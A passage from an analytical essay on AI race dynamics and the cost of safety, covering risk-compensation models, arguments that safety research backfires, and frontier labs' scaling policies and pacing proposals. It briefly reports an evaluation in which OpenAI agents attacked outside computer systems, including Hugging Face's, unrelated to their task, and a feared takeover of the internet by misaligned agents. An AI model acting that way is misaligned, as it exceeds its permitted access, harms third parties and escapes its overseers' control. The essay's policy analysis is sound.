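The process stops at what they call a performance boundary, where more performance would be prohibitively expensive. A company at the boundary can't turn extra safety into performance, so every further advance in safety reduces risk. In one of the group's examples, making alignment cheaper doesn't improve overall safety until companies reach the boundary.

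In this model, safety research may do the most good when companies care little about safety, because they are already at the boundary and have no restraint left to drop. Companies that care somewhat are holding back, and a small advance in safety gives them a reason to hold back less. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research also helps companies push the boundary outward, in which case even companies at the boundary would compensate somewhat.

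### A case where an advance backfires

In the two-lab example, both labs are careful when a fast lab would beat a careful rival 60% of the time (*w* = 0.6). Now suppose an advance makes the fast option safer but leaves the careful option's risk of disaster at 5%. The middle columns show what a lab can expect from each choice.

| Risk of the fast option | Careful against careful | Fast against careful | Careful against fast | Fast against fast | Both labs choose | Chance of disaster |
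|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.375 | Careful | 5% |
| 15% | 0.475 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.425 | Fast | 15% |
| 4% | 0.475 | 0.576 | 0.38 | 0.48 | Fast | 4% |

An advance that cuts the fast option's risk from 25% to 15% triples the chance of disaster, from 5% to 15%, because each lab now does better by choosing the fast option whatever the other does. Each lab's expected payoff also falls, from 0.475 to 0.425. A larger advance that cuts the fast option's risk to 4% also leads both labs to choose it, but everyone is safer than at the start. Any advance that leaves the fast option's risk between 5% and about 21% makes things worse.

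That range shrinks if the labs fear disaster more than losing. If a disaster at either lab is as bad for both of them as winning is good, an advance gives careful labs a reason to be fast only if it leaves the risk below about 13%. If a disaster is ten times as bad, that limit falls to about 6.4%, so the advance can't do much damage.

The example also exaggerates the problem because it has only two settings. A lab that wants slightly more speed has to accept three times the risk. With more settings, it could speed up slightly and keep some of the extra safety. Modeling Cooperation describes a net rise in risk as an edge case that requires two restrictive assumptions, that the advance works at every level of performance and that a particular formula determines who wins. They think this is highly unlikely in practice. More plausibly, companies cancel out part of the gain, or sometimes all of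 it.

Other models allow a reversal more readily. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which shares three authors with the safety-performance model, rival states sometimes avoid the riskiest technologies. Making those technologies safer then reduces the risk less than expected, or even increases it, because the states start using them.

The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han offers a little evidence for partial compensation, because players were somewhat more reckless when the maximum risk of a setback was 10% than when it was 60%. If winners played like everyone else, their average risk was about 6% in the 10% group and 34% in the 60% group, so the extra recklessness offset very little of the reduction in risk. But the two groups also differed in other ways.

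### One lab with no rival

Competition makes risk compensation worse, but Trammell shows that even a single lab can cancel out all the benefits of safety work. In this model, outside researchers do an amount of safety work *S*, and the lab then chooses a level of capability *C*. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is

*P* = e^(−*C*/*S*)

If there is no catastrophe, the lab gets *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The lab chooses *C* to maximize *P* × (*C* + *k*). If *S* is no greater than *k*, it builds nothing, because any AI would be too dangerous to be worth it. Otherwise, it chooses *C* = *S* − *k*.

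If *k* is 0, the lab matches every increase in *S* with an equal increase in *C*, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. If *k* is positive, as it would be for most people, more safety work lowers that chance. More safety work raises the chance at every level of *S* only if *k* is negative, meaning that the people at the lab think life without AI is worse than the catastrophe.

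These results depend on there being no limit to how much the lab can gain from more capability. Suppose instead that *k* is 1 and *C* can't go above 3:

| Safety work *S* | Capability *C* the lab chooses | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

The first safety work makes dangerous AI worth building, and the outcome gets worse until the lab reaches its limit. After that, further safety work improves the outcome. Trammell thinks aeroplanes followed a similar path. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer, and airlines didn't offset this by flying recklessly because passengers would gain very little from it. Racing drivers have more reason to take risks,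 since going slightly faster can win the race.

Trammell suggests that RLHF may already have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models. One reader replied that fear wasn't holding labs back much, so there was little restraint for safety work to undo. Trammell broadly agreed about the present but expects this to change if AI ever offers enormous benefits along with a large risk of catastrophe. The same reader pointed out that a lot of technical safety work shows people how dangerous a system is, which should make them more careful.

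### Stronger claims that safety research backfires

Risk compensation requires developers to change their behaviour because AI has become safer. The post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that research can raise the probability of catastrophe by slowing cautious labs. Its first premise is that labs with more capable AI improve faster, because they attract more investment and can use better models in their own research. The other premises are that cautious labs develop capability more slowly than reckless ones, that reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that, without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious labs adopt more of the new safety measures than reckless labs do. If these premises hold, new safety measures slow the cautious labs, the gap grows, and a more reckless lab ends up in the lead.

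Safety measures that work can still make the overall outcome more dangerous. Suppose one lab is committed to being careful and has a 5% risk of causing a disaster if it wins the race, while its rival is committed to being fast and has a 25% risk. If the careful lab wins 40% of the time, the overall chance of disaster is 17%. A new safeguard cuts the careful lab's risk to 1%, but slows it so much that it wins only 20% of the time. The overall chance of disaster rises to 20.2%.

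But the argument applies only to research that gives cautious labs more to do. If researchers instead make existing safeguards less burdensome, so that the cautious lab wins half the time, the overall risk falls to 15%. Lowering the alignment tax helps the cautious lab keep up, which is the opposite of the post's prediction.

The second premise, which may be the weakest by the post's own account, is also open to doubt. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. This argument is convincing for faults that customers notice, but much less so for rare catastrophes. In any case, the post recommends spending more on policy work, ideally without cutting research budgets. Its criticism is of safety research that no law requires anyone to use.

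In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai makes a related argument about which problems researchers should work on. A problem is "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, so they probably won't deploy an AI until someone has solved it. Solving such a problem brings deployment forward, which leaves less time for the problems that leaders don't notice. This assumes that leaders would wait. If competition would push them to release a system despite an obvious 20% chance of catastrophe, solving the obvious problem would save lives without bringing deployment forward.

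Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, go further. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her climb. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her get high enough for the fall to kill her, so giving it to her would be wrong. Their argument about AI has the same four premises:

1. AI will certainly have a serious safety failure, such as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
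2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase how powerful we should expect AI to be when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The natural objection to the first premise is that good enough safety measures might prevent the failure altogether. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. If AI would otherwise fail early and kill 10,000 people, and a later failure would kill a million, measures that prevent the early failure have to bring the chance of the later one below 1% to reduce expected deaths. They doubt this is achievable, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, and near-perfect safety requires a precision that destruction doesn't. They add that even if AI's power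 to protect people generally kept up with its power to harm them, its power to harm would occasionally be greater by chance.

Cappelen and colleagues also consider limiting the damage from a failure instead of preventing it, like putting a net under the climber. They expect this to face the same difficulties, but concede that a measure that does both could be worthwhile. For example, handles fixed to the cliff would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down. Another reply is that people would learn from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues think that if safety measures make the first failure worse, they will make later ones worse too. They admit they have no decisive answer to someone who hopes one terrible failure would persuade everyone to stop.

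LessWrong commenters raised two further objections to the paper. One asked whether it assumed its conclusion. This is largely fair, since if failure is certain, safety measures can only postpone it. Another pointed out that many people worried about AI mainly want to pause its development. A pause would keep AI from becoming more powerful, so the third premise is false for what may be the most important safety measure. Cappelen and colleagues would probably accept this, as they list a ban on some kinds of AI research among the possible implications of their argument.

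The third premise is doubtful for ordinary safety research too. It requires AI developers to build more capable systems with safety research than they would without it. A third reader noted that people seem to be rushing ahead even without any promising alignment methods. If developers would build equally capable systems anyway, safety research does no harm, and anything that makes a catastrophe less likely is worth having.

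Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that progress on alignment may do more harm than good because an aligned AI is easier for criminals to use. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replies that we should compare a world with alignment research to one without it. Companies will probably develop surveillance tools either way, so Yum shouldn't count the harms of those tools against alignment. Yum's list of possible harms also leaves out a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, the main harm alignment research is supposed to prevent. More dangerous misuse, such as help with biological weapons, does count against alignment, but Yum would have to show that it outweighs the benefit of preventing such a catastrophe.

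### When a lower tax needs a rule

In the two-lab example, the effect of research depends on which option it improves. If researchers make the careful option nearly as quick as the fast one, both labs become careful without any agreement. Making only the careful option safer also helps. Modeling Cooperation finds more generally that safety advances reduce risk if they don't carry over to higher-performing systems. Giving a safety advance only to the leading developer can also reduce risk.

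A lower tax is also enough when labs are already going as fast as they can. But if fear of disaster is holding them back, an advance can make a faster setting tempting before it is safe. A common rule is most useful in this second case. With *w* at 0.6 and the fast option's risk at 15%, a rule that makes both labs careful keeps the chance of disaster at 5%. It also raises each lab's expected payoff from 0.425 to 0.475, so both should want the rule.

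If research later cut the fast option's risk to 4%, the rule would have to change because it would force both labs to use the more dangerous option. A limit on the risk itself would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to measure the risk. Trammell suggests capping capability. In the table above, when *S* is 4, a cap of 1 on *C* would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 47% to 78%, and all further safety work would increase that chance.

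Safety rules can also backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and other firms that adapt it for particular uses. A weak safety standard that applies only to the adapting firms can make the final product less safe, while a stronger standard in the right place can improve both safety and performance. States may also be able to make a self-enforcing deal. In Stafford and Trager's model in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the lagging state sometimes agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

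Progress on safety can make restraint easier to sustain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that pace themselves advance only as fast as safety research does. Suppose their profits would grow by 20% a year if they both raced. If safety research advances at half the speed of racing, pacing reduces that growth to 10%. If it advances at 90% of that speed, profits still grow by 18%, so the firms have much less reason to race. Even then, racing can remain stable when the danger is low enough, because a firm that is level with its rival can't reduce the danger by stopping alone. The rival will keep racing.

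It is hard to predict whether a particular safety advance will need a rule. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that today's models have made such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Even if he is right, a government couldn't tell from that whether the next breakthrough will cut the risk of going fast from 25% to 4% or only to 15%.

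## What AI companies have done when safety cost them speed

AI companies have to decide how much speed to give up for safety without knowing how much safer another month of work would make their systems. The choice depends partly on whom they are trying to satisfy. Redwood Research expects a "rushed reasonable developer", which takes the danger seriously but has a rival close behind, to devote more resources to safety as it becomes more capable, because each further gain in capability is worth less to it than the last. In practice the effect is weaker, because discoveries leak to rivals through products, new hires, conversations at parties and hacking.

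A company that cares less about disaster may still give something up for safety because its staff insist. Employees it can't easily replace can threaten to quit, and they can bargain well because they know from the inside which safeguards matter and whether the company keeps its word.

Public pressure often achieves less than pressure from employees. Suppose a company will give up 2% of its usefulness to satisfy its critics. Restricting what AI agents can do on the company's own computers would use the whole 2% and cut the risk of disaster by 3 percentage points, but nobody outside would notice. Blocking a list of alarming questions would use only 1% and satisfy the press, but would cut the risk by just 0.1 percentage points. Employees who understood the danger would ask for the restrictions on agents, but a company that only needs to calm the public will block the questions and keep the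 other 1%.

Regulators face a similar problem because they have to choose safeguards in advance that inspectors can check, while companies lobby to weaken them. A government could instead limit the risk and let each company find the least burdensome way to comply. Redwood Research thinks this is implausible. It expects AI companies to run something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, and thinks a government that believed those numbers would do something far more drastic than choose between a 10% and a 20% risk.

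### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks. The company promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. It would therefore have to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe.

Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, in February 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, explains the decision by describing a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. A reasonable developer under time pressure would reason this way, but a company that mainly wanted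 to keep up with its rivals could give the same explanation, so the explanation doesn't show which kind of company Anthropic is.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that can automate AI research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even the most powerful states couldn't steal its models and use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan is to fund ambitious security research, record and analyse all critical AI development inside the company, and publish the results of systematic alignment tests on its models. The recommendations that go beyond this plan are roughly the part of the alignment tax that Anthropic won't promise to bear alone.

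Critics say Anthropic broke its word. In November 2026, the day before the company's stock market debut, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the statement's organisers also cited the abandoned promise. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should have done instead.

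Anthropic replies in the policy that it always intended the document to change, and that it would still strongly consider pausing to make its models safer. It added in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. But it always had that freedom, and the promise was meant to bind it once pausing became expensive. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping it became expensive. In its defence, a promise that it would have broken under pressure wouldn't have protected anyone, and admitting this early gives governments more time to write a common rule.

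### What Anthropic will do if its rivals are careful

Appendix A of the policy contains three narrower commitments, which depend on Anthropic's competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automated research. Anthropic will consider this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. Because gains multiply, a field that would normally advance 9-fold in a year would have to advance 81-fold.

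| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed these competitors' overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
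| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic has promised to delay only when it is clearly ahead or when all its serious competitors are demonstrably careful. The promise doesn't cover a close race in which even one of those competitors is careless or can't show that it is careful, which is probably the usual situation. Even when Anthropic is ahead, its promise lasts only as long as its lead, much as the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model can be only as safe as its lead allows.

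In these in-between cases, Anthropic may release a model partly on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. If this argument is a major reason for the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. If Anthropic thinks the whole industry is imposing a high risk, it must also explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

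On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market debut that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem to meet the threshold by itself. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already concluded that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that time was low. METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under double.

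Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause unless one of the conditions in Appendix A also holds. For a highly capable model, Anthropic must get an outside review if it removes important information from the public version of its risk report. It must also carry out its own list of security and alignment work, but it can keep developing more capable models in the meantime.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat careless rivals

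OpenAI and Google DeepMind also plan for less careful rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as published in April 2025, lets the company lower its safeguards against a particular danger if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

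The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they do much less good if only one company adopts them. It also says that Google DeepMind's own use of the framework may depend on whether others adopt something similar, but it gives no criteria for deciding this.

The difference between OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's matters most when nobody knows how careful the other labs are. OpenAI then has to keep its safeguards because it can't confirm that a rival lacks them, while Anthropic has no duty to delay because it doesn't have strong evidence that its rivals are safe.

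OpenAI's rule may change. The company was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### The market for image generators

Labs have some reason to worry that careful companies lose customers, because fewer people adopted the image generator DALL·E 2 than its less restricted rivals. OpenAI introduced DALL·E 2 in April 2022, gradually let people in from a waiting list, and at first barred them from uploading realistic faces. Stable Diffusion, one of the rivals, became available to everyone that August, and OpenAI ended its waiting list in September.

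OpenAI credited better filters for the wider release, though it looks like a company choosing a less safe setting because a rival had done so. Leike admitted that the difference in popularity is only a correlation. Stable Diffusion was free, and anyone could download and modify it, so people who preferred it may have been avoiding DALL·E 2's prices or waiting list rather than its filters. Measuring how much business the safeguards lost OpenAI would require offering similar customers the same product at the same price, with and without the safeguards.

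### From a call for a pause to a two-week wait

In 2026 the companies began to give up speed more openly. In April Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public, saying it was too good at finding flaws in software. In June the company called for a pause in AI development in which developers could verify that the others had stopped.

The timing made some researchers suspicious. Scientific American noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public days earlier, and that investors had recently valued it at close to $1 trillion. A warning that AI may soon improve itself suggests to investors that the technology is very powerful. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". A company that offers to pause only if everyone else does also gives up nothing until the others agree. One person quoted in the article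 was sure such a pause would never happen because "Elon Musk would never slow down".

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The employees could have pressed their own companies, as Redwood Research suggests, but they appealed to the government, which could slow all American labs at once.

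OpenAI slowed down after an accident during an evaluation that summer, when a group of its AI agents attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attacks had nothing to do with the agents' task. OpenAI also had early signs that its next model, Astra, might be extremely good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, describes how the company was strengthening its monitoring, alignment and security in response. Constantin puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. That is a large alignment tax, since Leike thought 10% might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch, although monitoring doesn't necessarily make a model's answers worse.

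OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, which it described as a competitive sacrifice, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. These measures show that a frontier lab will give up time and computing power to address a danger it has seen firsthand. They are weaker evidence that a lab would do the same for dangers nobody has seen yet. OpenAI also had commercial and legal reasons to act, because its agents had just broken into other people's computers.

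Dario Amodei drew a wider lesson from the incident in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that in 2026 an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

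Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees have. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which takes up staff time and reduces secrecy but needn't slow development much. The other two would slow it more, and they depend on other labs and on governments.

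Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and even Elon Musk backed Amodei's call, according to Axios. Their support suggests they might accept a common rule, but it doesn't show how much speed any of them would give up without one.

### Whether rivals copy good behaviour

Amodei hopes that one company's good behaviour will spread to others in a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a lab recovers part of the alignment tax by attracting better staff.

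The spread of outside evaluators is some evidence that Anthropic's example influenced other companies. In November, about two months after Anthropic's commitment, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, including METR, would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. But Anthropic's example may not have been the reason, since the White House Accord had recommended similar steps to the whole industry and OpenAI had just had a serious accident.

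Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to build superintelligence in order to set a good example also makes others race. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can set an example without leading, though he thinks it has less influence that way. Mowshowitz also suspects that some candidates praise a safety practice because they want Anthropic to hire them, which could mislead other companies about how important the practice is.

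The race to the top probably works best for practices that are easy to describe and barely slow the companies that copy them. A job applicant can easily tell a rival lab that it should admit outside evaluators, but pressure from recruitment seems much less likely to persuade a lab to release its main product three months late.

### The price of waiting

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei published a second essay proposing legislation with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader pacing of frontier development. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a lab couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

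David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping regulation for its own benefit. The charge is more plausible for the audits and risk assessments, which a trillion-dollar company can afford more easily than a small one, than for the waiting period. A waiting period would mostly restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, though it would also stop rivals from overtaking a leader by skipping the wait.

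Anthropic adopted its own wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended for everyone, and presents the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and the race. The difference may also show roughly how much a common rule matters, since Anthropic is willing to wait two weeks alone but says it would wait four to six times as long if its competitors had to do the same. But Amodei has said the 14 days may increase, and recommending a law is easier than obeying one, so neither number is a firm limit on what the company would accept.

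A waiting period delays progress by less than its full length, because the lab can keep doing research with its older model. Suppose a new model would let it do research 1.5 times as fast. In 14 days with the old model, it does what would have taken about 9 days with the new one, so it loses about 5 days. In general, if the new model multiplies research speed by *g*, a wait of *d* days loses

*d* × (1 − 1/*g*) days.

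If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast (*g* = 1.5), a 90-day wait loses 30 days. If it triples research speed, the 14-day wait loses about 9 days and the 90-day wait loses 60. The rule therefore slows a lab most when its models are improving fastest, which is when a speed limit is most useful.

Lifland (2026) reports more detailed estimates from the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The estimates assume the wait applies to every new model, and the 60-to-90-day version starts in January 2027.

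| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees some value in practising the method, but would like a longer wait. The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher. In September he compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says he should have written 85 instead of 50. He imagines six more generations of Claude after AI begins to improve itself. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and by the formula above the real delay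 would be even shorter.

Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because the company's other research continues.

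Both could be right, because they measure different things. If the next model comes out six weeks late, Anthropic might lose six weeks of sales and some customers to a rival, even though its researchers lose very little time. A safety measure can therefore be expensive for a company and still do little to slow the race. This delay may still be worthwhile if the company uses it to secure its models.

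It is hard to know how much of the six weeks Anthropic gave up for safety. A company that spends billions on a model has its own reasons to stop competitors from stealing it, and outsiders can't tell whether everything else would have been ready in November. The same uncertainty applies to the company's pause in the general release of new advanced models, which Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Amodei has promised to extend the training delay if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its safety and security by January. Doing so after a rival had taken the lead would be much stronger evidence that the company is willing to give up speed for safety.

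## Why a graded choice is hard to agree on and check

Outsiders can't tell how much of Anthropic's six-week training delay was for safety, so rival labs that wanted to match it wouldn't know how much to give up. Even a complete stop would be hard to arrange. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei agreed, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination is so hard.

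The labs would probably find it harder still to agree on settings for their tradeoff dials. The argument for this has five premises:

1. There are many dials, and no common unit for comparing them.
2. Outsiders can't see many of the settings.
3. A lab gains from relaxing a setting slightly, and nobody can easily prove that it has.
4. Labs and governments disagree about the risk, so they want different settings.
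5. The same setting costs some labs more than others.

All five are at least partly true, but disagreement and unequal costs would also obstruct an agreement to stop.

### Many dials and no common unit

Suppose several labs agree to test every new model for three months. One of them then starts having people read only a tenth of its AI agents' plans instead of all of them. It has kept the agreement but may have become more dangerous. The labs could add a rule on human review, but a lab could then give its agents more money or more computers. A lab can use any setting the agreement doesn't cover to regain the speed it gave up.

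It is also hard to compare different kinds of precautions. If one lab tests for three months and gives its agents unrestricted internet access, while another tests for one month and gives them none, nobody knows which is running the greater risk. Nobody can measure the probability of a disaster well enough to settle a dispute about it. If they could, labs could agree on an acceptable probability and each meet it in its own way.

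An agreement doesn't need to measure every safeguard in a common unit. Governments set separate minimum standards for a car's brakes, tyres and seat belts. The drawback is that a lab may waste effort on a standard that does little to make its own system safer. Negotiators could also limit something that most dangerous projects need, such as computing power, which would leave labs fewer ways to exploit the agreement.

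### Settings that outsiders can't see

A lab's rivals can see when it releases a model, but not how many people tested it or what the lab did with it before the release. A lab that had promised three months of testing could assign two people to it instead of two hundred.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how much secrecy there can be before an agreement breaks down. In this version of their model, two firms keep pace with safety research, but each sees what the other has built only after a fixed delay. If one discovers that the other has sped up, it races from then on. By then its rival has a lead, which it keeps because both firms now move at top speed.

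The longest delay that pacing can survive depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose that racing for a year raises a firm's own profits by 40% and lowers its rival's by 20%, that safety research advances at half the speed of racing, and that firms discount future profits by 30% a year. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is the same however far the leader gets ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give these limits:

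| Yearly risk of disaster from racing | Longest delay in detection that pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None, since the firms would race even if they saw everything |
| 11% | About 6 months |
| 12% | About 13 months |
| 15% | About 3 years |
| 20% or more | Any delay |

The inputs are invented, but they illustrate how secrecy does the most damage when the risk is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Firms that think racing is very dangerous have little reason to cheat, even when nobody is watching.

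Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside a lab, such as METR's, could shorten or eliminate the delay. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit evaluators. In the model, though, pacing becomes easier because the rival learns about the lab's progress, so an evaluator who reports only to the lab wouldn't help.

Telling rivals everything could backfire. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, openness about capabilities raises the risk when a small lead almost guarantees victory, and lowers it otherwise. But the states in that model have no agreement to enforce. Labs with an agreement could ask an evaluator to report whether each lab has kept to its setting, but not how capable its best model is. That would expose cheating while giving away less about who is ahead.

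### Small relaxations

In the earlier two-lab example, a lab that would never accept a 25% risk of disaster could still gain by raising the risk from 5% to 6%. To stop it, an inspector would have to prove that the lab had switched to a setting that looks almost the same as the old one.

Suppose an agreement requires people to approve at least 90% of an AI's plans, but at one lab only 87% are approved. To have an 80% chance of catching the lab, and at most a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a lab that is exactly at 90%, an inspector needs a random sample of about 670 plans. Suppose instead that the agreement requires people to approve every plan, and the lab again falls short by 3 percentage points. The inspector then needs only 53 plans for the same 80% chance. A single unapproved plan proves the breach, and a lab that obeys the rule can't fail the inspection if the records are accurate.

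An intermediate level of a safety measure is therefore much harder to police than full use or none. Negotiators can make rules easier to police by allowing no exceptions, but this usually sacrifices more capability. For example, a company whose agents make millions of plans a day couldn't comply with a rule that people must read every plan.

A mistaken accusation can start a race, because the firms enforce the agreement by threatening to race if either breaks it. In the simplest arrangement that Fudenberg and Koh describe, both firms race forever after any departure from the agreed pace. If an inspector checks every three months and wrongly reports a breach one time in twenty, there is a 46% chance that the firms will start racing within three years even if neither cheats. A milder punishment, such as a fine or a few weeks of racing, would do less harm after a false alarm but would also deter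 cheating less.

### Disagreement and unequal costs

With the numbers in the table above, a firm that puts the yearly risk of disaster at 8% would rather race, even if it could see everything its rival did. A firm that puts the risk at 25% would want to pace itself even without any threat of punishment. Better inspections won't bring these two firms to an agreement, because they disagree about how likely a disaster is.

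However, this disagreement would probably do more harm to talks about a halt. If one lab wants to wait 14 days before using a new model in its research and another wants 90, they can settle on 40, but there may be no middle ground when one wants to stop and the other doesn't. Still, a 40-day wait would reflect how hard each side bargained, and it may achieve very little if finding a dangerous fault takes 60 days.

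Both a graded agreement and a halt would also burden some companies more than others. Waiting periods weigh most on the leading labs and audits on small companies, while a halt would preserve the leader's advantage and leave whoever had just bought the most chips with little use for them. A graded agreement gives each company more opportunities to push for the rule that hurts its rivals most, but it also gives negotiators more to trade, since a lab might accept a longer wait in return for lighter audits.

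Companies left out of the bargaining have reason to distrust the result. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy about a voluntary framework that came out of an August meeting between the White House and the leading AI companies. Labs that aren't allowed to read such a framework can't tell whether it favours their larger competitors.

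### Holtman and Byrnes on enforcement

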